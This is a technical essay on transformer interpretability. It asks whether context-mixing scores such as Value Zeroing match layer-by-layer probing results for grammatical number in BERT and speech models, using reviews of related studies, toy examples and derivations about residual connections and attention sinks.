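- XLSR-53 and XLSR-1 have 24 encoder layers, which turn audio into vectors, and produce text directly from the last one. Both had gone through fine-tuning on French transcription.
- Whisper, in its base, small and medium sizes, has an encoder for the audio and a decoder that writes the text one token at a time. The decoder can draw on the words it has already written as well as on the encoder's output.

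Cue contribution in this study is the dot-product version of cue alignment, computed for whole words. In XLSR-53, it was highest in the middle layers, especially layers 10, 12 and 15. It was low and uniform in the same model with random weights, so the peaks must come from training. In Whisper-medium's encoder, scores were close to those of an untrained model, except for slight increases at layers 19–21 and 23–24. The cue contributed much more in the decoder, mainly through the written determiner or pronoun.

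Value Zeroing and norms gave largely consistent results, while raw attention was uniform and less informative. The BERT study also found raw attention weak. These results again give little reason to prefer Value Zeroing to norms.

### Where the speech probes matched the scores

Mohebbi and colleagues expected that layers with a higher cue contribution would encode number "more strongly and/or accessibly". At each layer, they trained a logistic regression probe to predict the target's number. They measured its accuracy by three-fold cross-validation, training on two thirds of the examples and testing on the remaining third, then repeating this so that each third served once as the test set.

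In both XLSR models, accuracy rose sharply in the middle layers, especially at layer 10, where XLSR-53 also had one of its peaks in cue contribution. In the Whisper encoders, it rose more gradually, with a jump in Whisper-medium at layer 20, one of the layers where that model's cue contribution was slightly higher.

These matches are suggestive, but they are based on comparing the curves, and the paper reports no correlation coefficient. Five of Whisper-medium's 24 encoder layers had a raised cue contribution, so a jump at a random layer would land on one of them about a fifth of the time. The match in XLSR seems more convincing because the peaks are clearer and appear in the middle of the network.

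The probe might have had other ways to predict number. Some nouns occur mostly in the plural, so recognising the noun from its sound would help. A small error in the word boundaries could also include part of the determiner in the target's audio. But that should help in the earliest layers too, so it wouldn't easily explain a sharp rise at layer 10. It is harder to rule out that the probe relied on recognising the noun, because XLSR may identify words better in its middle layers. Testing the probe on nouns absent from its training data would address this.

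### Why the untrained decoders did so well

Probes on the Whisper decoders were almost perfectly accurate, but they were also very accurate on decoders with random weights. Mohebbi and colleagues suggest that the probe was using the identity of the word. The decoder works with written text, where *livre* differs from *livres* and *le* from *les*. Even random weights usually give different inputs different vectors, so a probe can learn which words are plural even when the model is untrained.

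High probe accuracy in the trained decoder is therefore poor evidence that the decoder got the target's number from the cue. The mixing scores show a large contribution from the cue in the decoder, the largest in any part of Whisper, but the probe can't confirm that this contribution made number decodable.

BERT's mask and the French audio avoid this particular problem, because in both the singular and plural targets start out the same.

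### What has followed since 2023

No replication of the layer-by-layer comparison on a current large language model has been found. The closest direct follow-up is Amirzadeh and colleagues' work on several gender cues, by a team that included two researchers from the 2023 studies. They paired Value Zeroing with an intervention on the models' predictions instead of a probe. They used base-sized models because their computing resources were limited, and left larger models to future work.

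Repeating the BERT experiment on a current model would usually require changing its design, because most large language models predict the next token and have no mask. To study the verb in "The pictures of some hat were", we would have to probe the last token before it, *hat*, which is itself singular. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) shows that the verb's number can often be predicted from such a token alone. For its agreement probe on Pythia-410M, a small next-token model, a baseline that used only the final token before the verb was 84.7% accurate, compared with 66.9% for always guessing the more common number.

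One solution is to put an uninformative token before the verb. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) did this with a two-layer transformer trained on template sentences, where a special token always marked the position of the verb. A probe for the subject's number was at least 99% accurate. In three of four training runs, blocking attention from that token to the subject in one layer reduced the model's accuracy to about 50%. The fourth model also moved some of the information in the other layer, and blocking this attention in both layers had the same effect. In this simple setting, we can trace the number to specific attention links and decode it at the destination, but a large model trained on ordinary text could move it by many more routes.

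Cue alignment would be harder to interpret if information from the cue reached the final token indirectly, through other tokens. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". In Gemma 3 12B, they swapped parts of the attention output between the two versions and measured the effect on the model's preferred answer. The direct path from the negation to the final token had an effect of only 1.3%. Most of the effect seemed to pass to words like "the capital of" around layers 8–11, and then to the final token around layers 22–25.

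By layer 22, negation had changed the final token's representation in a similar direction across examples, with an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to the mean change. Yet if we scored only the direct contribution of *not* to the final token, we would probably conclude that little mixing had taken place. A probe could therefore succeed at a layer where *not* itself had a low score. Yoon and colleagues also found that negation changed the model's attention to words like *Spain* more than it changed those words' value vectors. Value Zeroing applied to *not* would miss this effect, because it keeps the attention weights fixed.

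Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, came closer to the original comparison, but followed models through training instead of across layers. They used ambiguous nouns such as *lamb*, which means food after *marinated* and an animal after *friendly*. For each attention head in two Pythia models, they measured attention from the noun to the disambiguating word. They also measured how well distances between the noun's representations in different sentences matched human judgements of how related the meanings were. The distance comparison tests whether the representations distinguish the senses in a way that resembles human judgement, although it isn't a trained probe of word sense.

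Changes in some heads' attention accounted for up to 77% of the variation in this second measure during training. As with layers, successive checkpoints of one model are not independent, and many things improve together during training. One of the main heads in the smaller model, Pythia-14M, attended mostly to whichever word came immediately before the noun. In "friendly sort of lamb", it attended to *of* instead of *friendly*. Results on BLiMP could be misinterpreted in the same way, because its cues are also nearby.

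Rivière and Trott then disabled the query and key matrices of selected heads and measured the representations again. Unlike a correlation, this tests whether those heads help encode word sense. In Pythia-14M, the share of variation in human judgements that the representations explained fell by about 0.03 more than when they disabled other heads in the same layer. This is a substantial effect, since the intact model's score was only 0.15. In Pythia-410M, the extra effect averaged about 0.001 across layers and was absent in the best layer. The selected heads may still have mixed in useful information that other heads also supplied.

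*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studied how 12 newer models combine the pieces of a word that the tokeniser has split. An intervention and a probe identified the same critical layer. At that layer, probes trained on words in context scored between 0.86 and 0.99 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. In some models, probe performance peaked within the first 10–15% of the layers, while in others it built up over the first third. These results give some support to the general idea behind the 2023 comparison, but the study measured the effect of an intervention, which is different from a token's share of a mixing score.

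*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses another measure of mixing on ten models, from BERT to models with around 30 billion parameters. It measures how much each word's representation varies across 128 different contexts, on the assumption that a word that absorbs more context will vary more. Unlike Value Zeroing, this measures everything a representation has absorbed up to a layer. Words that carried less information by themselves tended to vary more.

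Cho and colleagues also tested specific pairs of words, including singular and plural nouns followed by *is* or *are*. They saved the verb's representation from a prompt where it followed the noun, inserted it into other prompts, and measured how much the output changed. Information generally moved more strongly between matching words. The measured effect therefore depends on whether the noun and verb agree, which cue alignment does not take into account.

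The term "mixing score" can be misleading in recent work. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses it for the average entropy of the attention weights, which is high when a token spreads its attention evenly and zero when it attends to only one token. A head in which a verb attends only to its subject would get a score of zero, even though the subject might contribute a lot. Such scores can describe how widely a layer gathers information, but they would be a poor substitute for cue alignment in a comparison with a probe for number.

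The probing results may also differ. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that probes for sentence structure did not predict how accurately different models handled subject–verb agreement in BLiMP. Of the phenomena tested, only agreement between pronouns and their antecedents showed a significant relationship, and the paper advises caution even about that result. A replication should therefore measure the model's accuracy separately, as the BERT study did.

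In BERT, compression increased steadily towards the later layers. In Llama models, *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) generally found more usable information about the context in intermediate layers than in the final one. The amount tended to rise through some of the middle layers and then level off or fall. If a probe for number followed the same pattern, a mixing score that only increased with depth would not match it.

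## What a layer adds and what it has accumulated

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* infers from a mixing score that the masked token's representation should encode number better where Value Zeroing gives the cue a large share. The paper does not spell out the steps in between, so the list below is a reconstruction of what the inference needs. No paper cited here states it in this form.

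1. Scores from different layers are comparable, so a cue share of 40% at one layer means more mixing from the cue than a share of 20% at another.
2. What a layer adds to a representation tracks what its output contains.
3. A position still stands for the word that entered the model there.
4. A larger contribution carries more of the property that the probe tests for.

Premise 3 fails if the position of *of* already holds information about *pictures*, and premise 4 fails if a long contribution carries information about the noun's topic but not its grammatical number. The other two premises compare layers, so they can fail even when every contribution is what it seems to be. Of the two, premise 2 causes the larger problem for the BERT study.

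### One layer's addition and the running total

A mixing score describes what one layer adds to the target. A probe takes the target's whole vector as input, including what the residual connection has carried forward from earlier layers. A probe may therefore be more accurate at a later layer than at the layer with the largest mixing score, because the layers in between have each added a little more.

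Take an invented model with six layers, in which a probe for number starts at 0.50 on the embeddings, the accuracy of guessing:

| Layer | Cue score | Probe accuracy | Increase over the previous layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.945 | 0.005 |

The cue's context-mixing score is highest at layer 3, which is also where the probe's accuracy increases most. Yet Spearman's rank correlation between the score and the probe's accuracy is −0.60, because the last layers mix in almost nothing from the cue but have the highest accuracy. They retain the information that layer 3 added. The correlation between the score and the increase in accuracy from the previous layer is +0.94.

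A rank correlation with accuracy can also be misleadingly high. Accuracy in this table rises at every layer, so any score that also rises at every layer correlates perfectly with it, even the layer number, which contains no information about the model's workings. Adding up the cue scores to match the accumulated accuracy doesn't help. The running total (0.08, 0.20, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.78) also has a rank correlation of 1.00 with accuracy, but so would a running total of any positive numbers.

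### The shared trend with depth in the BERT study

The BERT study compared each layer's cue alignment with its compression, a probing score that reflects what has accumulated up to that layer. The paper reports that this score "goes up monotonically along the layers". If so, ranking the layers by compression is the same as ranking them by depth, and each reported correlation is the correlation between a mixing score and the layer number. Value Zeroing's 0.65 then means that its cue alignment tends to be higher in later layers. A made-up score that gave the cue 1% at layer 1, 2% at layer 2 and so on would have had a correlation of 1.00.

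The correlations would also have been identical if compression had risen by equal steps from the first layer to the last, because ranks ignore how much compression changes from one layer to the next. Those changes contain the information about individual layers.

The paper also uses these correlations as evidence against gradient scores. But when a probe curve only rises, any score that is highest in the early layers will correlate negatively with it, even a perfectly accurate mixing score in a model that does most of its mixing early, as in the six-layer example. The paper may still be right about gradient scores, since gradients measure something other than context mixing, but the negative correlations add very little evidence for that conclusion.

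The paper also compares the jumps in compression at layers 4 and 9 with the higher cue alignment at those layers. This comparison is better suited to the question because it relates what a layer adds to what the probe gains, so accumulated content does not distort it. However, it rests on only two layers. If layers 4 and 9 had the two highest alignments of the twelve, two randomly placed jumps would have a 1 in 66 chance of matching them. If four layers had high alignment, the chance that both jumps would fall among those four would be 1 in 11. The paper doesn't say how many layers it counts as high, and it reports no correlation between alignment and the increases in compression. Its code is public, so this correlation should be easy to compute.

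### Probing increases directly

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, argue that a property's place in a model should be the layer where the most new usable information appears, and not the layer where a probe does best. Their simplest measure is the increase in the table above:

$$\text{Acc}(l_i) - \text{Acc}(l_{i-1})$$

They also adapted conditional probing by taking the previous layer as the baseline:

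$$\text{Acc}([l_i; l_{i-1}]) - \text{Acc}(l_{i-1})$$

A probe trained on both layers together can detect gains that the difference between the layers' separate accuracies does not show. Suppose a layer makes grammatical number readable in 10% of the sentences and unreadable in another 10%. Accuracy is the same before and after the layer, but a probe trained on both could improve by up to 10 points.

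Kunz and Kuhlmann applied these measures to seven 12-layer BERT models, each trained on a different language. One task was to predict the position of a word's syntactic parent in the sentence (the parent of a subject, for example, is usually its verb). On average, probe accuracy peaked at layer 6.1, while the largest increase came at layer 2.1. In the German model, accuracy peaked at layer 9 and the largest increase came at layer 2. Under the measure that conditions on the previous layer, the first three layers supplied an average of 67% of all the gains across the network.

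They did not compute mixing scores. But an accurate score for these tasks could well be highest around layer 2, and comparing it with probe accuracy would then make it look less accurate.

The layer with the largest gain varied between the seven models, and the paper notes that residual connections might let information skip layers, which would make local gains harder to interpret. The measures also don't account for what a layer loses. The two versions gave similar patterns, so the simple difference may be good enough, at least for tasks like these.

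A more direct test of premise 2 needs a model in which we know beforehand which layers can bring in the relevant information. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, trained small language models that nearly meet this condition. One of them has 18 layers, numbered from 0. Its odd-numbered layers can attend to the whole preceding text, while its even-numbered layers can attend only to a window of 128 tokens. They hid one of eight possible numbers in a text of about 16,000 tokens, asked for it at the end, and trained a logistic regression probe to read it from the last token's representation at each layer. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

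| Layer | Attention reaches | Probe accuracy | Change from the previous layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Whole text | 39.2% | +26.6 |
| 8 | 128 tokens | 33.1% | −6.1 |
| 9 | Whole text | 76.6% | +43.5 |
| 10 | 128 tokens | 61.5% | −15.1 |
| 11 | Whole text | 75.8% | +14.3 |
| 12 | 128 tokens | 69.1% | −6.7 |
| 13 | Whole text | 85.0% | +15.9 |
| 14 | 128 tokens | 80.2% | −4.8 |

In these middle layers, accuracy rose at every layer that could reach the hidden number and fell at every layer that could not. The accuracy levels do not follow the same pattern. Layer 14 lowered accuracy but still has the second-highest level in the table, ahead of layer 9, which raised accuracy by 43.5 points.

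The separation is not perfect, because a window layer can still pick up the number from a nearby token if an earlier layer has copied it there. This may be why accuracy rose from 22.6% to 28.3% at layer 8 of a similar model with a window of 512 tokens. After layer 13, accuracy fell at the full-attention layers as well, so a layer that can reach the information does not always add it.

The drops in accuracy also show that probe accuracy doesn't rise through the layers in every transformer. In a model of the same size with full attention in every layer, accuracy peaked at 95.3% at layer 10 and fell to 74.9% by the last layer. Qiao and colleagues suggest that later layers blend the retrieved information into more abstract representations, where a simple classifier can't separate it as easily. In BERT, by contrast, the masked token's representation has to keep the verb's number until the last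 layer, because the model predicts the word from that position.

### Increases can share a trend too

Depth still affects the comparison when accuracy is replaced with its increase at each layer. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so once a probe reaches 0.94, the remaining layers can add little to it, however much they mix in. Increases therefore tend to shrink with depth. In the six-layer example, a meaningless score that falls from each layer to the next has a correlation of 0.77 with the increases. Gradient scores, which fell steadily with depth in BERT, might also correlate well with the increases just because both shrink with depth.

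One remedy is a partial correlation, which removes what two measures share with a third. With $s$ for the cue score, $g$ for the increase and $l$ for the layer number, it is

$$\rho_{sg \cdot l} = \frac{\rho_{sg} - \rho_{sl}\,\rho_{gl}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sl}^2)(1-\rho_{gl}^2)}} = \frac{0.943 - (-0.60)(-0.771)}{\sqrt{(1-0.36)(1-0.595)}} \approx 0.94$$

After correcting for depth, the cue score keeps its full correlation with the increases, so depth does not explain the match in this example. For the falling score, the denominator is zero, so the corrected correlation is undefined. The same happens if we use accuracy instead of its increase, because a strictly rising probe curve has the same ranks as the layer numbers. No correction can separate a rank correlation with such a curve from depth.

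### Two ways for a probe to improve at a layer

Premise 2 could fail even if both sides of the comparison are increases, because other things besides mixing make a property easier to read. The following argument is derived from the architecture and is not a published finding.

Let $r$ be the target's representation as it enters a layer, $a$ everything that attention writes to the target's position, and $r'$ the layer's output there. The residual connections, the normalisations and the feed-forward network all work on that position alone, so $r'$ is a function of $r$ and $a$. Processing can't create information about the label $Z$, which gives

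$$I(Z; r') \leq I(Z; r, a) = I(Z; r) + I(Z; a \mid r)$$

The last term is what attention's output reveals about the label that the target didn't already contain. If it is zero, the layer can't increase the information about number at the target. New information about the label can therefore reach a position only through attention. (The vector $a$ has to include the target's own value vector, because the weight on it depends on the other tokens' keys. A noun could in principle signal its number by changing the weights alone, and Value Zeroing would not register this.)

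The inequality holds for mutual information, but the feed-forward network can still make grammatical number easier to decode without attention, as in the XOR example. A probe's accuracy may therefore rise at layer 9 because attention brought in information from other tokens or because the feed-forward network made existing information easier to decode. A mixing score is relevant only to the first explanation.

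The two steps can also happen in different layers. Suppose layer 3 of the six-layer model still mixes in the most from the cue, but each gain in probing accuracy appears one layer later because the next layer's feed-forward network has to re-encode the information first. The gains become 0, 0.06, 0.09, 0.25, 0.03 and 0.01, and their correlation with the cue scores drops from 0.94 to 0.66, even though the mixing scores are as accurate as before.

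Conditioning on the previous layer does not separate the two sources either. With the XOR code, a linear probe that receives both layers still improves, although the new layer contains no new information.

Comparing a linear probe with a stronger one can help distinguish a layer that adds information from one that makes existing information linearly decodable. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trains a linear classifier, an MLP and a random forest at every layer to predict a word's dictionary form and its inflection, including number. It treats differences in their performance as evidence of how the representation encodes each property. If an MLP improved at layer 3 but a linear probe improved only at layer 4, this would suggest that layer 3 added the information and layer 4 made it linearly decodable.

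Another option is to probe in the middle of a layer, right after the residual connection adds the target's old vector to attention's output. If the attention weights were constant, the target's own part of that sum would be a linear function of $r$, so it couldn't make anything newly readable to a linear probe. Any improvement at this point would have to come from other tokens or from variation in the weights. A further improvement by the end of the layer would be re-encoding. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* probed only complete layers, so its jumps at layers 4 and 9 could come from either part of the layer.

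Mixing can also leave a probe's accuracy unchanged. Lasri and colleagues found that a linear probe can recover nearly all the number information at BERT's masked verb by about layer 7, so anything later layers bring in about the subject's number is mostly redundant. We should therefore expect a high cue score in those layers to come without any increase in probe accuracy, and this wouldn't count against the score.

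### What normalised scores leave out

Premise 1 is risky because normalised scores leave out how much a layer mixes. This omission can reverse a comparison between layers, even though every layer's scores are on the same scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose the raw Value Zeroing distances for all tokens sum to 0.50 at one layer and 0.01 at another. If the cue accounts for 20% of the total at the first layer and 80% at the second, its raw scores are 0.10 and 0.008. Cue alignment is four times as high at the second layer, although removing the cue's value vector changes the target far less there.

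How much this matters depends on how much mixing varies between layers. According to Kobayashi and colleagues, it varies a good deal. Their mixing ratio averaged 18.8% in BERT, but individual values ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%. Over all tokens, the ratio also tended to fall with depth (rank correlation −0.67 in BERT and −0.98 in RoBERTa). Normalising the scores hides that trend.

The distortion is probably smaller for masked tokens. Their ratio was between 19% and 30% in the middle and later layers, which means that the context contributes about 0.23 to 0.43 times as much as the token's own part. The amount of mixing therefore differs by less than a factor of two between these layers. This difference could still reorder layers whose cue shares are close, and a correlation over twelve layers is sensitive to such changes.

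Reporting the raw distances would help, but they aren't automatically comparable either. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports that in some language models, one or two dimensions capture nearly all the variance in the middle layers, and cosine distance is sensitive to such dimensions. If the toy layer's output had a third coordinate of 10, removing the cue would change it from (1.17, 0.40, 10) to (1.17, 0, 10), a cosine distance of 0.0008 instead of 0.0538. The second coordinate would change by as much as before, and a linear probe could read it just as well. The cue's share within the layer would still be above 90%.

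A comparison that holds up with both shares and raw distances seems reasonably safe.

### The dispute over the residual connection

Researchers disagree about the mixing ratio because of the same distinction between what a layer adds and what it has accumulated.

Kobayashi and colleagues take the low ratio to mean that BERT's layers mostly preserve tokens, and they argue that this fits other findings. Several studies had replaced or removed the learned attention patterns of many heads with little loss in performance, which would be surprising if each layer depended heavily on them. BERT's training also favors preserving tokens, since most of the input words are unmasked and correct, and the model only has to reproduce them.

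*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* replies that the residual connection dominates the ratio, even though the vector it carries already contains context. At layer 9, that vector has already passed through eight layers of mixing, so counting all of it as the token's own content would make the representation look much less contextual than it is.

A rough calculation suggests that both sides can be right. If each layer replaced 18.8% of a token's vector with context, the part untouched by context would be less than half after four layers and $0.812^{12}$, or about 8%, after twelve. This is only an illustration, because vector lengths don't combine this simply and some of the information a token receives from its neighbours originally came from that token. But it shows that each layer can preserve most of what it receives while the network as a whole mixes almost everything. The ratio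 is therefore a sensible measure of what a single layer adds, but a poor measure of how contextual a representation is.

The reply also applies to the paper's own experiment. The paper is right that the residual connection carries context from earlier layers, so the probe's input contains that context too. Compression at layer 9 therefore reflects what all nine layers have mixed in and re-encoded, while cue alignment at layer 9 excludes the first eight by design.

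## How large a contribution is and what information it carries

A mixing score for *pictures* at layer 9 is a score for the position where *pictures* entered BERT. It is evidence about the noun's number only if that position still represents the noun (premise 3) and larger contributions carry more information about number (premise 4). Both premises are partly true of BERT, but they are likely to fail for grammatical number.

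### How much of a word stays at its position

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured both how well a position's representation identifies its original token and how much that token contributed to that representation, in the same pre-trained BERT. The measurements used 408 sentence pairs averaging 58 tokens per pair.

To test identification, they trained a linear map at each layer to turn a position's representation back into the embedding that entered the model there. A token counted as identified if the closest input embedding in the same text was the right one. Guessing would succeed 1.7% of the time. Looking up the closest embedding without a map worked well up to layer 4, after which the success rate fell steadily. With the map, the rate also declined with depth but was still 93% at the last layer. BERT seems to change how it stores a token's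 identity across layers, since a map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of the tokens at layers 11 and 12.

For the second measurement, they introduced a gradient score called Hidden Token Attribution. With $e_i^l$ as the representation at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $x_j$ as the input embedding of token $j$, the score is

$$c_{ij}^l = \frac{\big\|\partial e_i^l / \partial x_j\big\|}{\sum_k \big\|\partial e_i^l / \partial x_k\big\|}$$

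The numerator measures how strongly a small change to token $j$ at the input would change the representation at position $i$. Unlike Value Zeroing, it covers all layers up to $l$.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median contribution of a position's own token | 30.6% | 14.4% | 10.7% |
| Positions where another token contributes more | 0% | 18% | 30% |

At layer 12, another token contributes most at 30% of positions, but the linear map fails to identify the original token at only 7%. So for at least 23% of positions, the map identifies it even though another token has a higher score. A token can therefore contribute a small share of the mixing and still be easy to recover.

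The identification test is easier than picking a word from BERT's whole vocabulary, because choosing one token out of 58 takes about 5.9 bits of information, while choosing one out of about 30,000 would take about 15. The input embeddings also include each token's position, so the map could succeed by recovering the position instead of the word. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position fully explains the result, because earlier work found that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3. Mapping to word embeddings without the positional part would be a more direct check.

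The attribution figures are also limited because the gradient ignores the length of the input vectors. An equal share in a text of 58 tokens would be 1.7%, so a median of 10.7% is still about six times the average token's contribution. From layer 4 on, nouns, verbs and adjectives generally kept more of their own contribution than prepositions and determiners. In the running example, the position of *pictures* should therefore stay closer to its original word than the position of *of* does to its own.

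### What other positions hold

Premise 3 requires more than being able to identify *hat* from its position. If that position also contains the grammatical number of *pictures*, its contribution to the masked verb doesn't come from *hat* alone.

Brunner and colleagues also trained maps to recover neighbouring tokens up to three places away. These maps succeeded much less often than the maps for a position's own token, and their success fell for more distant neighbours and in deeper layers. But a representation can contain a neighbour's grammatical number without identifying the neighbour.

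Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, tested whether a word's representation carries information about other words in the sentence, using five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge". They trained an MLP probe on the final-layer representations of one word, such as the verb, to predict a property of another, such as the number of the subject. Each task had 4,000 training sentences and 1,000 test sentences. All the verbs in the number task were in the past tense, which has the same form for singular and plural subjects. As a control, they trained the same probes on GloVe vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. These probes beat chance only on the word whose property they were predicting.

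In BERT, every word in the sentence strongly encoded the subject's number, although the object noun did so somewhat less. Probes recovered the subject's gender only around 75% of the time at every word except the subject itself. GPT processes text from left to right, and probes on it were at chance before the subject and nearly perfect after it. The results were similar when the researchers moved the words apart, as in "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge".

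Each task used only 100 target words, so the probes may have relied on recognising nouns from the training sentences. Klafka and Ettinger found that probes using any position in BERT could pick the subject out of 30 candidates far more often than chance. But these probes were far from perfect, so noun recognition probably doesn't explain all of the success with grammatical number.

The study covered only the last two layers of each model, so it can't show when information about grammatical number reaches the other words. If that information reaches *hat* while the masked verb is still taking in information from other words, the verb can get it through *hat*.

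### How *hat* can pass on the number of *pictures*

Suppose an early layer has copied the subject's number to *hat*. At a later layer, the value vector at *hat* is (0, 0.5) for a plural subject and (0, −0.5) for a singular one. The value vector at the subject is (0, 2) for *pictures* and (0, −2) for *picture*. The masked verb enters this layer as (1, 0). It attends to *hat* with a weight of 0.6 and to the subject with a weight of 0.02, and the rest of its attention goes to tokens whose value vectors are zero.

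| | *Pictures* | *Hat* |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the masked verb | (0, 0.04) | (0, 0.30) |
| Share by norm | 12% | 88% |
| Share by Value Zeroing | 2% | 98% |

The output is (1, 0.34) for a plural subject and (1, −0.34) for a singular one, so a linear probe can recover the subject's grammatical number perfectly, but cue alignment is close to zero. The scores could even suggest that the model relies on the distractor, when *hat* actually supplies the right answer. Removing the direct link from *pictures* would reduce the magnitude of the second coordinate only from 0.34 to 0.30 and leave its sign unchanged.

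Something similar probably happens in BERT, as Lasri and colleagues' experiments with cut attention links suggest.

Rollout would recover part of the missing contribution. If it estimates that 10% of the representation at *hat* came from *pictures*, it raises the noun's share from 12% to about 21%, even though all of the number information came from the noun. Rollout assumes that a head passes on a position's contents in proportion, but a real head reads only a small subspace of them. A decomposition that carries the contribution vectors through the layers, as DecompX does, could in principle trace the whole 0.30 back to *pictures*.

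We could also redefine the cue as every position from which a probe can read the subject's number. That would fix this example, but in the last layers of BERT the cue would include almost the whole sentence, so cue alignment would be high for nearly any score.

### Deep layers that use only the original word

Relaying information through value vectors may be less necessary in the later layers of a model than in the earlier ones. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, trained next-token models in which some layers computed their value vectors from the original token alone. The queries and keys still depended on context. They measured the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better, and ran these comparisons on a 12-layer model:

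| Value vectors | Layers changed | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with context | None | 0.854 |
| Copied from the first layer | All 12 | 0.872 |
| Copied from the first layer | Last 4 | 0.849 |
| Computed from the token's embedding by each layer, with a learned scale | Last 4 | 0.845 |
| The same, plus the standard value vector | Last 4 | 0.845 |

Removing context from the value vectors in every layer hurt the model, but removing it from only the last third of the layers helped slightly. Putting the context back into those layers made no further difference. He et al. therefore replaced the value calculation in each of these layers with a table that stores one value vector per word. In a 24-layer model with 780 million parameters, this also gave a lower loss than standard attention.

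Premise 3 is nearly true by design in the deep layers of such a model. The value vector at *hat* is the same whether the subject is singular or plural, so it can't pass on the subject's number. The subject's number could still affect how strongly other tokens attend to *hat*, because the key at *hat* depends on context.

These results show that a model can learn to do without context in its deep value vectors, but they don't show how existing models work. Standard training does nothing to keep context out of those vectors, and BERT may rely on it. Average loss could also change only slightly while loss on a few difficult sentences, such as those with distractors, changes more.

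### A large constant and a small signal

Premise 4 can fail even if we attribute every contribution to the right word. Suppose the target enters a layer as (1, 0, 0) and receives two contributions. The first is (0, 5, 0) in every sentence. The second is (0, 0, 0.01) if the subject is plural and (0, 0, −0.01) if it is singular.

The first contribution has 99.8% of the combined length but carries zero bits about the subject's number, because it is the same in every sentence. The second carries the full bit when the labels are equally common. The contrast is more extreme under Value Zeroing, where removing the first contribution moves the output by a cosine distance of 0.80 and removing the second moves it by 0.000002. This difference in size doesn't affect mutual information, because multiplying a signal by any nonzero number leaves its information unchanged.

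A probe may not ignore it. Many probes add a penalty for large weights, which limits overfitting but also makes small signals expensive to read. For a logistic regression probe that sees only a signal of $\pm\varepsilon$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\ln\big(1 + e^{-w\varepsilon}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2 = \ln\big(1 + e^{-m}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2\varepsilon^2}m^2, \qquad m = w\varepsilon$$

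Here $w$ is the probe's weight and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. On the right-hand side, making the signal ten times smaller has the same effect as making the penalty a hundred times stronger. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the trained probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.97, so encoding each label takes about 0.05 bits. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the probability is 0.501 and encoding each label takes 0.996 bits, so compression would be close to 1.

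Accuracy would still be perfect in this example, because even a tiny weight has the right sign. That changes once the representation contains other variation. Suppose a 768-dimensional vector has the signal in one coordinate and independent random noise, with a standard deviation of 1, in the other 767. A strongly regularised probe trained on $n$ sentences has an accuracy of roughly

$$\Phi\left(\varepsilon^2\sqrt{\frac{n}{767}}\right)$$

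where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probe gives some weight to noise coordinates that happened to correlate with the labels in training. With 2,000 sentences, it would be right about 95% of the time for a signal of 1 but only 50% for a signal of 0.01.

Rescaling every coordinate to the same standard deviation before training would make the small signal large enough for the probe to use again. This works less well if the signal shares its coordinate with something that varies much more, because rescaling then enlarges both.

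How well a probe can distinguish singular from plural sentences depends on how much a contribution differs between them, relative to other variation. The contribution's total length also includes whatever is the same in both. Replacing a plural noun's value vector with the singular noun's, as in a counterfactual version of Value Zeroing, comes closer to measuring this difference.

### Attention sinks

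Real models contain something close to the large constant. An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention while adding little information. The separator in the toy layer is one example. In next-token models, the sink is usually the first token of the text.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* that 94% of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B gave the first position a weight above 0.3. Llama puts the same marker at the start of every text, and in a left-to-right model the first position can attend only to itself, so its representation is identical in every text at every layer. Its value vectors therefore carry no information about whether the subject is singular or plural, whatever their length.

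The attention weight on the marker can still vary, so the marker's total contribution needn't be constant. A head could also convey information by attending less to the marker and more to other tokens, but that information would come from the queries and keys, not from the marker's content.

Removing the marker did not remove the sink in Llama. The share of heads above the threshold fell only to 89%, and almost all of the change was in the first two layers. An ordinary word now occupied the first position, but after two layers its representation pointed in nearly the same direction in every text. In Mistral-7B, removing the marker reduced the share of heads above the threshold from 87% to 2%.

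Peng and colleagues attribute this to the first position's restricted view. Every other position averages value vectors from several tokens, and averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter result. If the value vectors have length 1 and an average cosine similarity of $\alpha^2$ with each other, a weighted average with weights $p_j$ has an expected squared length of

$$\alpha^2 + (1 - \alpha^2)\sum_j p_j^2$$

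The first position attends only to itself, so the sum is 1 and the length stays at 1. For a position that attends evenly to ten tokens, with $\alpha^2 = 0.5$, the length falls to about 0.74. Feed-forward networks in the first two layers use this difference to turn the first position's vector into a very long one with a fixed direction. Later layers normalise their inputs, so it is mainly the vector's direction that affects them.

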